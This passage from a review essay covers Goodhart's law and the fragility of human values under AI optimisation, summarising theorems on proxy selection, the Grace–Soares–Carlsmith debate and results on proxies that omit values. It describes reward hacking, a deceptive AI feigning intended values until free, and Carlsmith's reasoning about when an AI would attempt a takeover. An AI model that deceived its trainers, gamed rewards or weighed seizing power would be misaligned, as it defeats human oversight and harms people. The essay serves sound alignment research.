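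The old proxy worked because it overrated excellent options as often, and by as much, as mediocre ones. Once excellent options were no longer overrated, the highest scores went to overrated mediocre ones. So making a proxy more accurate for outstanding outcomes, but not for ordinary ones, can make the result of strong selection worse.

Not every kind of dependence does this. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let V and X be jointly normal with covariance c. If V has variance a and X has variance b, the average V of options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

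m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The quantity a + c is the covariance between V and the proxy. When it is positive, the two tend to rise together among ordinary options, and average V keeps growing with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign" because the goal still reaches its maximum even though the correlation fades among the selected options. They guarantee it by assuming that V varies more than the error does. That assumption fails in the example with variances of 1 and 4, where a covariance of −1.5 between V and the error would give an option scoring 10 an expected V of −2.5. But that proxy would already be negatively correlated with V before any selection, so a developer could see that it was useless by testing it on ordinary options. Such tests can therefore reveal the problem when errors are jointly normal, and the dangerous errors are those that behave differently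 in different regions, as in Kwa and colleagues' example.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which selection drives the goal, V, to its minimum. They call this "strong", whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form required only a negative correlation. In this case V is never below 0 and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly where V is small. For one choice of parameters, options scoring above 20 have an average V of about 0.0025. Surprisingly, as the cutoff rises, this average falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a given large error is then stronger evidence of a small V.

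El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting on a proxy can do unlimited harm. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, but its tail gets thicker as V gets worse. The average V of the selected options then falls towards minus infinity. A tester who checked the proxy's bias and typical error at each value of V would get the same results for good outcomes and terrible ones. This is much closer to the kind of error the fragility argument requires than independent noise is. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang built the example to show that such a case is possible, and they don't claim that it is typical.

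Their toy recommender system shows how a dependent error might arise in practice. A program suggests items to a user, asks for feedback and adjusts. The user's stated preferences drift towards what the program has already shown, and the measure used to compare programs underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn programs, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The program that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal. The best available program scored 56,539 on the true goal.

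### Which tails do real proxies have?

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards mostly appeared normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

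Sampling seldom reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own output. If the chat model produced that text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, but its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35, about the same as from picking the best of 1.7 million candidates. This search therefore did not find the exploit described in the theorem, a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence.

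These measurements cover only the reward, and nobody can observe the error without knowing V. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. Light tails also don't make a proxy safe. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true performance fell under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because error and value depend on each other.

Future rewards may also come from sources that produce extreme values more often than a small reward model does. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that financial returns and personal wealth are heavy-tailed, and that agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators often obtain values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent trained to maximise its expected wealth might do best with a policy that has a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account.

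But true utility may be heavy-tailed too. One successful drug or company can be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. If V has a heavier tail than the error and the two are independent, the theorem's result is reversed, so strong selection yields extreme values of V and the error hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that the proxy remains an excellent guide in this case.

The usual reply is that the error probably has the heavier tail, since proxies often fail in practice and most of them work only because people keep watching and revising them. That record shows that large errors happen, but not how they compare with the largest real gains. A better reply is that comparing tails settles the matter only when error and value are independent. Otherwise, the result depends on how good or bad the outcomes with enormous errors are. The KL theorem provides no guarantee here either,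 because when V itself has a heavy tail, a small divergence no longer keeps the average V near its starting value, and that average could fall without limit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the error's tail or predict when selection will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, though they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. This uncertainty about when harm begins is a good reason to stop early if overshooting could do far more damage than stopping short. It is a weaker reason to expect harm by default, because in some of those families selection keeps helping indefinitely. To show that harm is likely, someone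 would have to say which outcomes a proxy overrates and why those outcomes tend to be bad.

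## The dispute over how fragile values are, 2019 to 2024

Yudkowsky's three futures show which outcomes a proxy might overrate and why those outcomes would be bad. But in each, the goal leaves out one whole value, as it might if a person wrote it by hand. In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned whether a machine that learned its values from examples would make that kind of mistake, and whether a mistake would permanently determine the future. The argument that followed lasted for years, and much of it was about pictures of faces.

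### A face without a nose

Grace guessed that learned values would be slightly off in many places, like faces generated by a machine-learning system, but would not lack a whole feature. A system that has processed many thousands of photographs might get an ear slightly wrong, but it hardly ever leaves out the nostrils. Someone describing a face from memory might forget to mention them, and a stranger who drew the face from that description would produce something horrible. Grace thought even handwritten values could be better than Yudkowsky's examples suggest, because those examples show what one person might forget in an hour, and a hundred people working for a hundred years would forget much less.

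*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which lists gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, uses eight computer-generated portraits from the website This Person Does Not Exist to support the comparison. Grace did not select the portraits for quality, and almost none of the site's faces look deformed. She writes that Yudkowsky showed only that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which is an odd meaning for "fragile" and implies little about smaller errors.

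Her point holds even if human values combine in the way that is worst for her, as factors in a product. A future with ten qualities that each score 0.95 out of 1 is still worth about 0.6 of the maximum. (At 0.5 each, it is worth about a thousandth, so "small" has to mean small.)

However, those scores describe the future people get, while the machine's errors are in what it values. A machine that values each quality 5% too much or too little won't necessarily produce a future that is 5% worse. If it can gain a little of a quality it overvalues by giving up all of another, it may do so. Grace's comparison covers the size of the error in the learned values, but not what a powerful optimiser would do with it.

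Grace adds that "human values" are a range rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse for you, on average, than one run by another human. The AI's values therefore don't have to match the ones its developers were aiming for exactly, but nobody knows how close they need to be.

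She gives two reasons why d might be large. The first is that training uses a limited number of examples, which more data can fix. The second is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. In that case d could be any size. A commenter had made the same objection in 2019, arguing that once a system is deceiving its trainers, training no longer keeps its real goals close to the intended ones. The face comparison therefore applies only to unintentional errors in learning.

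### How fast people can correct mistakes

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on an AI taking control abruptly and keeping its values forever. Grace asked what would happen if AI systems instead gradually took over more of the world's work while people kept modifying and replacing them. The outcome would then depend on how quickly people corrected the systems' values compared with how quickly the systems gained influence. Both are empirical questions, and in 2019 she had seen little analysis of them.

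Suppose AI systems make 1% of important decisions today and their share doubles every year. They will make half of them in a little under six years. If people halve the remaining error in the systems' values each year, about 2% of the original error will be left by then. If each halving takes three years, about 27% will be left. Whether a future with 2% of the error is wonderful or worthless depends on how fragile values are, but 2% is much better than 27%.

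Grace pointed out that the world is already full of things that aren't aligned with broad human values, including corporations, political processes and a few very strange individuals. Laws and social pressure mostly keep them in check. One commenter replied that these checks work because nobody is much more powerful than everyone else. No government has managed to eliminate dissent, for example, but an AI more powerful than most other actors combined might, even if it had gained that power slowly. Another commenter accepted that imperfect AI could improve on present institutions, but worried that the arrival of very capable AI might be the last good chance to fix whatever is still wrong.

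Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI x-risk avoids them. For instance, they argue that a slightly superhuman AI may do best by working within the system, but that later ones will be more capable and eventually one will be able to take over alone. A reader replied that the capability needed for a takeover would rise too, because people would get better at controlling AI and could use some systems to watch others. If so, the outcome depends on whether AI capability rises faster than the level needed for a takeover, which is the question Grace started with.

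### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, replied briefly on Twitter to Grace's 2022 list, saying he would be impressed when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An AI that acts on its values looks for the future that scores highest, rather than a typical example of a good one, so the right comparison is with the image that scores highest for being a face.

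The programs that generate faces don't search for the most face-like image. The one behind Grace's website came from training two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. After training, the website needs only the generator. To find the most face-like image, someone would have to take a network that scores images, such as the discriminator, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the score.

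A commenter on Grace's 2019 post had already proposed the same test with cats. If the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like looks like a cat to people, then perhaps the future that a machine rates as best would look good to them too. The commenter also quoted a guide to visualising neural networks, which reports that optimising an image this way produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of noise and meaningless patterns. This is good evidence for Soares's view, though it concerns image networks in general. One of his defenders predicted that a face discriminator would give equally strange results, but said they had not tried it.

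One of Soares's critics said that "the faciest possible thing" should mean the generator's most probable face. You can find it by setting all the generator's random inputs to zero, the peak of the bell curve they come from. The critic posted the result, which was a normal human face. Soares's defenders replied that probability is the wrong thing to maximise. Somebody who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most probable one, and a language model's most probable text tends to be one word repeated over and over.

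One of Grace's defenders suggested that an AI could plan the way a diffusion model makes images, by looking for plans that are both good and realistic. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. A classifier's score can steer each step towards what the user asked for, while the model's knowledge of ordinary images keeps the result believable. An opponent agreed that the method works for faces, but only because faces are common in the training data. If you removed every face from that data and then steered the model towards faces, the opponent predicted, you would get nightmarish images or nothing usable. The best possible future may be at least as unfamiliar to a machine as a face would be to a model trained without them.

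The other counter-reply is that nobody needs to use the model the way Soares describes. People who want a friend don't search for whoever most strongly triggers their sense of "potential friend", and they would be alarmed by someone engineered to trigger it. An AI might likewise use what it has learned about human values to choose plans without searching for whatever scores highest on its own scoring system.

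That may be true of some possible AIs, but reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy to raise a reward model's score, so it does optimize against the scorer. The usual KL penalty keeps the policy near ordinary text, which makes the process more like steered image generation than like changing pixels without restriction. How well the face comparison applies to a real system therefore depends on how strongly its developers optimize for the score and how well the penalty constrains the policy.

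In a recorded conversation about Grace's list, Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez found further differences between faces and futures. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly by looking at it. But a plan for the world can look excellent and turn out terribly, so a system trained on people's judgments of plans learns what looks good to them. An AI's mistakes could also do more harm. If a face generator fails once in a million attempts, somebody sees a strange picture and the developers can fix the problem. If an AI makes a million decisions a day with the same failure rate, and any failure could be catastrophic, it has about a 37% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

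Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but not because of her arguments. He and Fernandez agreed that the faces show a thing's complexity is no reason to think machines can't learn it, provided people can reliably judge the results. That is a problem for anyone who argues from complexity alone, though it leaves open how a learned score behaves when a machine maximizes it.

### Fragile to which errors?

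About a year after Grace's 2019 post, a reviewer on the AI Alignment Forum argued that many of the people discussing it were answering different questions without noticing. Value fragility measures how much worse the outcome gets when you change the motives of whoever is shaping the future. To measure it, you have to specify which changes you mean, which the reviewer calls the perturbations, and how those motives lead to outcomes, which the reviewer calls the dynamics.

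Whether value is fragile can depend on how the goal is wrong and what kind of AI pursues it. The goal might contain some random error or leave out a value entirely. The AI might maximise the goal, pick a reasonably good action at random, or be one of many AIs in a society that can regulate them. People who imagine a single all-powerful maximiser will say that value is fragile, while those who imagine a gradual spread of useful and partly regulated systems will say that it isn't. The two groups may agree completely about human values and disagree only about which machines people will build.

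The reviewer also found a missing step in Yudkowsky's original claim. It is nearly true by definition that if nothing that shapes the future has human values, the future won't be optimised for them. But to conclude that the future will be almost worthless, you also have to assume that a decent world uses up resources and that most other goals are better served by using those resources differently.

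John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, preferred to frame the problem as one of distance. Two goals that a machine represents as similar may be disastrously different to a person, and the reverse is also possible. He would therefore ask under which measure of distance values are fragile, rather than simply whether they are. The answer can then apply to many scenarios. In a sudden takeover, for instance, the measure that matters is probably how similar things are in the AI's own representation.

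He and the reviewer worked out a formal version. Let u be the true utility and u′ a slightly altered copy. An optimiser picks the state of the world that maximises u′, and the loss is the difference in u between that state and the best one available. If u′ differs from u by at most ε in every state, the loss is at most 2ε, so values are not fragile to errors of that kind. If u′ is wrong by a huge amount about a few states, the loss can be much bigger.

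Wentworth's toy model looks at how u falls away from its peak in different directions. Suppose that near the best state

u ≈ 100 − 10a² − 0.1b²,

where a measures how far the oxygen in the air is from ideal and b measures how far the colours of buildings are. An altered goal that shifts a by 3 costs 90 points, but one that shifts b by 3 costs less than 1. And if something prevents the AI from changing the atmosphere, its mistaken goal about oxygen does no harm. Values can thus be fragile to one error and robust to another of the same size, and limits on what an AI can do may matter as much as its goal. Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems. An obvious one is that the formula is only good near the best state, whereas the worry about powerful optimisers is that they will end up a long way from it.

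Some dynamics would also make errors shrink. A *value learner* is an AI whose goal is to do whatever people want and which treats its current idea of what they want as a first guess. According to *fragility of value vs llms*, a LessWrong discussion, such an AI would have good reason to keep studying human values to do its job better. Human values would then be an attractor, meaning that a system that starts close enough to them moves closer. The first guess would still have to be good enough that the AI didn't kill everyone while learning, and knew that people want it to be honest and want to be able to switch it off. Nobody yet knew how to build a value learner that met those conditions.

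People still often state the thesis without specifying which modifications to a description of human values it covers. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), for example, states it for an accurate description that someone has modified, but doesn't say how. Taken literally, this covers every modification, including those too small to change which world is best. The mathematical models the paper discusses get definite results by assuming a particular kind of modification, such as leaving out one thing people care about.

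### Two agents with slightly different values

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states the thesis for any two agents, human or not. Value fragility is the claim that if the values of agents A and B differ slightly, even after each has reflected on them, a future optimised very intensely for A's values will, by default, be worth little by B's.

In this form, the claim usually applies in both directions. If people would find an AI's ideal future almost worthless, the AI would probably find people's ideal future almost worthless too. Carlsmith thinks this could make an AI more likely to attempt a takeover when success is uncertain, because it would place so little value on a future in which people stayed in charge.

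He separates fragility from the question of whether reflection makes people's values converge. Two people from very different backgrounds might reach exactly the same values if they thought for long enough, in which case fragility could be true without giving either any reason to fear the other's ideal future. Or they might always disagree, but only in ways that left each quite happy with the other's best future. You should expect to dislike what somebody else would do with unlimited power only if small differences survive reflection and intense optimisation then magnifies them.

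Carlsmith also asks how intense the optimisation has to be. The paperclip example needs hardly any, since even a half-hearted paperclip maker produces very little that people want. But paperclips are nowhere near human values, so the example is little help in judging values that are *slightly* wrong. A better example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has somewhat odd ideas of what those words mean. On ordinary tasks it would act much like an AI with the right ideas. Their behaviour would differ clearly only if something pushed them into situations where the odd ideas and the right ones led to very different actions.

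The best formal case for fragility that Carlsmith knows of is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy stops tracking the goal outside the familiar range. A state with the highest possible proxy score may then be no better on average than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody.

He warns that this isn't a proof, because it doesn't explain when and why the link breaks. That explanation matters because the theorems on selection imply a complete return to the average only for some kinds of error.

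### Paperclippers to one another

In *An even deeper atheism*, published earlier in 2024, Carlsmith tests the argument by applying it to people. The argument from extremal Goodhart doesn't require the difference in values to be of any minimum size, and people's values do differ. He therefore asks whether each of us is, in effect, a paperclip maximiser from everyone else's point of view.

Some moral theories give similar advice about most everyday decisions but could lead to very different outcomes if their followers had unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The first group might fill the universe with bliss, and the second might empty it so that nothing could suffer. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to San Francisco area train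 lines that share a track for several stations before heading to opposite ends of the map.

Even people with the same moral theory might not be safe from one another. Two classical utilitarians could have slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure, and each would want to fill the universe with something the other considers a poor copy. You might not even be able to trust yourself next week, after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith deliberately takes the reasoning to this absurd end to show where its assumptions lead. He says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he himself thinks a great many people would produce futures far better than paperclips.

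He finds the same problem in Soares's account of how AI goals go wrong. Soares expects early AIs to be messy tangles of drives that could end up with almost any goal as they sort out their internal conflicts. Human minds are also messy tangles of drives, and they sort out conflicts as they reflect. People do have more in common with each other than with any AI, including their bodies, genes and upbringing, but someone who relies on these similarities has to explain why they are enough.

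A commenter on the essay thought the argument would make ordinary population growth a disaster. If adding powerful beings with different values to the world is always bad for you, you should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, because your share of power would be ten times as large. Hardly anybody does, and more people also means more inventions, trade and company. The commenter applied the same reasoning to AIs of roughly human ability, but allowed that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against people.

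The population example is a good answer to the view that differences in values are bad in themselves. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a single optimiser, because no human has ever had unlimited power. As Carlsmith says, people live together under checks and balances, so they don't find out what their neighbours would do with such power. Human coexistence is therefore good evidence about differing values when power is limited, but much weaker evidence about what happens when it isn't.

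### Values that need few resources

Many fears about AI assume that the AI always wants more. A paperclip maximiser values the second galaxy of paperclips as much as the first. Some values instead *saturate*, meaning that a modest amount nearly satisfies them and anything beyond it adds very little.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that gets 99% of everything it could want from a small share of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. People offer it one galaxy out of a thousand, but it could instead try to seize them all, and would get nothing if it failed. An AI whose values saturate in this way should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 99%, whereas a chance above 0.1% is enough for an AI with values like a paperclip maximiser's. Saturation makes a peaceful arrangement much more attractive but doesn't guarantee one, because an AI that was practically certain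 to win would still take the galaxies for the last 1%. This is why Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover may not need fragile values, and that fragility matters more for what happens to everyone else afterwards.

It also matters whether human values saturate. Suppose an AI gives 99.9% of its concern to paperclips and 0.1% to human flourishing, and divides all resources to maximize the weighted total. If flourishing increases in direct proportion to resources, people get nothing, because each unit of resources adds more to the total as paperclips. If instead a share s of resources produces s/(s + 0.000001) of the best life people could have, a millionth of all resources gets them halfway there. The AI's best plan is then to give people about one part in 33,000, which gets them 97% of the way.

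The 0.1% still has to go to what people really value. If it goes to a slightly wrong version, the question of fragility arises again on a smaller scale. Human values also may not saturate. Carlsmith describes the hope that people's selfish wants will be satisfied and leave room for more generous ones as a convenient empirical assumption. He adds that if saturation does help people live with each other, perhaps developers could give AIs values that saturate too.

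### Many powerful agents

People tend to worry less about fragile values if they imagine many powerful agents rather than one. Carlsmith shares some of this intuition but can't find a strong argument for it. If one agent with the wrong values would fill the universe with paperclips, several such agents might divide it into regions of paperclips, staples and drawing pins. Sophisticated agents might also agree to merge their goals and act as one, in which case having many of them makes no difference.

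Having many agents does make a difference if one of them has your values, because you then get a share of the future, and if your values saturate, a share may be nearly as good as the whole. Carlsmith sets this case aside and asks whether many agents would be better for someone whose values none of them have. One possibility is that competition stops each agent from getting the last few per cent of what it wants, where the strangest outcomes may lie, but he can't think of a convincing example. Another is that agents who constantly have to deal with each other create something healthier than separate private empires. He thinks this is worth exploring, but says someone needs to explain how it would work.

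A balance of power also protects only those who have some power. Carlsmith notes that in Yudkowsky's picture, the AIs might reach a comfortable settlement among themselves that leaves out people, who have nothing to offer and no means of defence. He puts more weight on agents who care at least a little about how things go by others' standards, and on credible promises to share power, made before anyone is strong enough to break them.

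### What the argument has to assume

If any difference in values is ruinous under intense optimisation, then nobody should trust anyone, including their own future self, with great power over the long run. Someone can accept that conclusion, and a milder version is ordinary political wisdom. But the argument then applies to unchecked power of any kind, and gives no special reason to worry about machines except that they may be the first to acquire such power.

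Anyone who argues that AIs are worse than people has to accept that some differences in values are not ruinous, including most of those between people, and then show that an AI's differences are likely to be larger or of a more harmful kind. That second claim is about what training produces, and Grace's example of the faces is some evidence against it. Soares could reply that an AI might match people closely in every situation anyone has tested and still differ from them in extreme ones. But people's values may also differ from each other in extreme situations, so he would have to show that an AI's values diverge sooner or further.

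Either way, the worst conclusion follows only if an optimiser pursues outcomes far into the future, optimises hard enough to reach unfamiliar situations, and can no longer be corrected by the time anyone notices the problem. A reward model that helps a chatbot choose between a few drafts meets none of these conditions.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that if an AI's long-term goals aren't exactly right, and give no real weight to anything that is, then optimising for them extremely hard produces a roughly valueless world. But he argues that a safe AI doesn't need exactly right long-term goals. In his view, it needs to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, and only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, people use image classifiers successfully even though the classifiers still make mistakes on specially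 constructed pictures that would never fool a person.

Carlsmith sees several ways this could fail. An AI that refuses certain actions might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover. If its motives are strange, people will also find it harder to predict how those motives will apply in a new situation, and the AI may have to pass its first serious test. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange drives of smarter-than-human machines to keep them from seeking power.

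## What happens when a proxy omits or misweighs something people value, 2020 to 2026

In each of Yudkowsky's three futures, a machine gives no weight to one thing that people value. A machine may damage what it gives no weight to, just as a factory manager paid only for output will dump waste in the river next door if that is cheaper than treating the waste. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this observation into a theorem, first presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. Under their assumptions, a machine that maximises a proxy reduces whatever the proxy omits as far as possible.

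In 1991 the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers similarly shift their effort towards measured tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had also described the problem informally, writing that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". A reviewer quotes this remark on the NeurIPS page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

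### Why the machine strips out what the proxy omits

In the model, a list of numbers describes the state of the world, one for each feature people care about. True utility and cost both rise with every feature. Each feature has a minimum value, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Having more of one feature therefore uses up resources that could have gone to another.

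The proxy is a *subset proxy*, meaning that it includes only some of the features people value. It rises as any of the included features increases. The machine gradually moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The results don't depend on how it gets there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the scores for all four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

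Suppose no score can go below 0, and the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. At first the machine can raise revenue and engagement without lowering the other two. If it then trades diversity and well-being evenly for more revenue and engagement, it passes through the best possible state, where all four scores are 5 and true utility is 20. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, is only 10 there. It reaches its maximum of 14.1 when revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are both 0. True utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

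A proof by contradiction shows that omitted features fall to their lower bounds. Suppose the machine has maximized the proxy, but an omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Reducing that feature slightly would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. The machine could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum.

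This argument requires every feature to use up shared resources. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that assumptions of this kind were "doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader might think the paper had shown more than it had. Suppose a proxy counts a factory's output but omits its workers' health. If sick workers produce less, making them sicker frees no resources, and the machine has a reason to keep them healthy. But it would keep them only as healthy as output requires, just as Yudkowsky's pure optimiser explores only while exploring helps it reach its goal.

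Another reviewer objected that the model assumes a machine that can do almost anything, whereas engineers build and test systems for specific tasks. A system's task limits which features it puts at risk. A program that only ranks videos can remove the variety from what people watch, but it can't use up their air. The theorem covers more of what people value as machines gain more ways to affect the world.

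### Happiness at the expense of beauty

Maximising a proxy that omits something people value doesn't always do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) asks what else has to be true for harm to follow. In one of his examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. A machine that maximises y alone gives up as much x as it can, which also maximises true utility.

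Another of Neth's examples has a different result. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below 0, and true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Happiness gets harder to add the more of it there is, and so does beauty. The best state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness (x) alone. If the world starts at (3, 3), the machine might take the following route.

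| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The machine has spare resources at the start, so it can raise happiness without reducing beauty. After that, each point of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last point adds only 0.08. By then, a small amount of resources would raise true utility 19 times as much if the machine used it for beauty instead of happiness, but that would lower the proxy.

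Whether people end up worse off depends on where they started. If they started at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Reaching the same end point from (2, 2) raises it from 4 to 4.25.

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the shortfall from the best feasible state, which is 2.4 here. It measures how much people should be willing to give up to find out what they really value and maximise that instead. *Actual proxy loss* is the shortfall from the present state, which is 1.75 for people who start at (3, 3) and −0.25 for people who start at (2, 2).

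Neth also points out that the proof about omitted features does not require people to value what the proxy measures. It therefore applies even to a proxy chosen only because it usually correlates with what people want, as step counts correlate with health. If walking competes for time with sleep and everything else that keeps a person healthy, someone who maximises steps will eventually give up sleep. The correlation fails here because the optimiser takes resources away from what people wanted, whereas in the theorems about selection a correlation failed because the highest scores went to options with large errors.

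### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when maximising a subset proxy can do unlimited harm. Their condition is that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a *compact* set, which here means one that includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Loosely, they say, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each feature brings diminishing returns or takes steadily more resources to increase.

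If the condition holds, then for any subset proxy, any omitted feature and any utility level u, however low, the machine will eventually push true utility down to u or below, provided the feature's lower bound is low enough. To see why, consider all the feasible states with true utility of at least u. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy score. The machine can beat that score by reducing the omitted feature further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy. The state that maximises the proxy must therefore have true utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so no weaker condition would give the same guarantee.

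In the happiness example, suppose beauty can fall to −10, where negative numbers mean ugliness. Happiness then rises by only another 0.07, but true utility ends up at about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, true utility ends up near −96.

Neth objects that the theorem guarantees less than it seems to. The happiness example satisfies the compactness condition, yet a machine that starts at (2, 2) leaves people slightly better off, because beauty reaches 0 and can't fall any further. The theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, but real lower bounds may not be that low. A website's diversity, for instance, can't fall below zero.

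He also objects that the condition rules out reasonable utility functions. Suppose no state of the world can have a utility below 0. Every affordable state is then worth at least 0, including states with less and less beauty, so the set goes on forever and isn't compact. But a proxy can obviously fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order as before. The machine still ends up in a worse state than (3, 3). (The fall looks much smaller on this scale, however, from 0.998 to 0.986.)

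### Balance instead of compactness

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy takes every omitted feature to its lower bound, so if Minimal Balance holds, the machine can't reach a best state, though it may still improve on the present. The happiness example satisfies this condition whatever state the world starts in.

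He compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, and says that a good settlement would leave something for the people the proxy doesn't represent. The comparison makes the condition plausible but doesn't prove it. For example, when true utility is x + 2y and both features use the same amount of the budget per unit, the best settlement gives as little as possible to x.

*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today's. If this is true, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition holds for people who start at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not for people who start at (2, 2), whose present state is worth only 4.

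Neth gives the example of a university department that tries to publish as many papers as possible. It might do better research overall by letting the significance of each paper fall a little. But if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers can make up for it.

These conditions also assume less about utility. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states, and Minimal Balance only that some states are best. Someone who doubts that numbers can measure how good the world is could accept either.

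Actual Balance resembles Yudkowsky's premise that losing certain single values would make the future almost worthless. It is easier to believe because it requires only that the loss would make the future worse than today. But its conclusion is also weaker, since "worse than today" may mean only slightly worse. Its plausibility depends on what the proxy omits. Few people would accept a world without consciousness for any amount of wealth, but many would give up handmade furniture to be rid of disease. A crude proxy such as profit omits so much that it almost certainly omits something essential. This is harder to argue about a proxy that people have spent years refining.

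None of these results includes a timescale. Neth notes that they describe where the machine ends up in the long run. True utility might fall from the first step, or it might rise for a long time first. In the table above, the machine achieves 80% of the possible gain in happiness before true utility drops below its starting level, so people who stopped it there would lose nothing. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study people who keep revising the proxy as the world changes.)

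*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a possible example in a medical model. AI judges using a rubric preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

### Proxies that omit nothing

Winter Cross and colleagues show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy may be inadequate even if it includes everything people care about. They study a *tradeoff proxy*, which rises with every feature people value but may weigh the features differently than people do. A machine with such a proxy ends up on the *frontier*, the set of feasible states where one feature can rise only if another falls.

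However, the frontier can contain very different states. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, each point on the frontier is the single best state according to some tradeoff proxy. The worst tradeoff proxy therefore leads to the frontier point people value least. The researchers call a proxy *partially catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation brings true utility down to some stated level or lower, whatever method the optimiser uses. For any given level, such a proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has true utility at or below that level.

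The proof starts from the fact that, by definition, no feasible state is better than a frontier state in one respect without being worse in another. With two features, we can therefore draw a line of equal proxy scores, shaped like a slightly opened letter L with its corner at the chosen frontier state, that touches the feasible region only there. All other feasible states have lower proxy scores.

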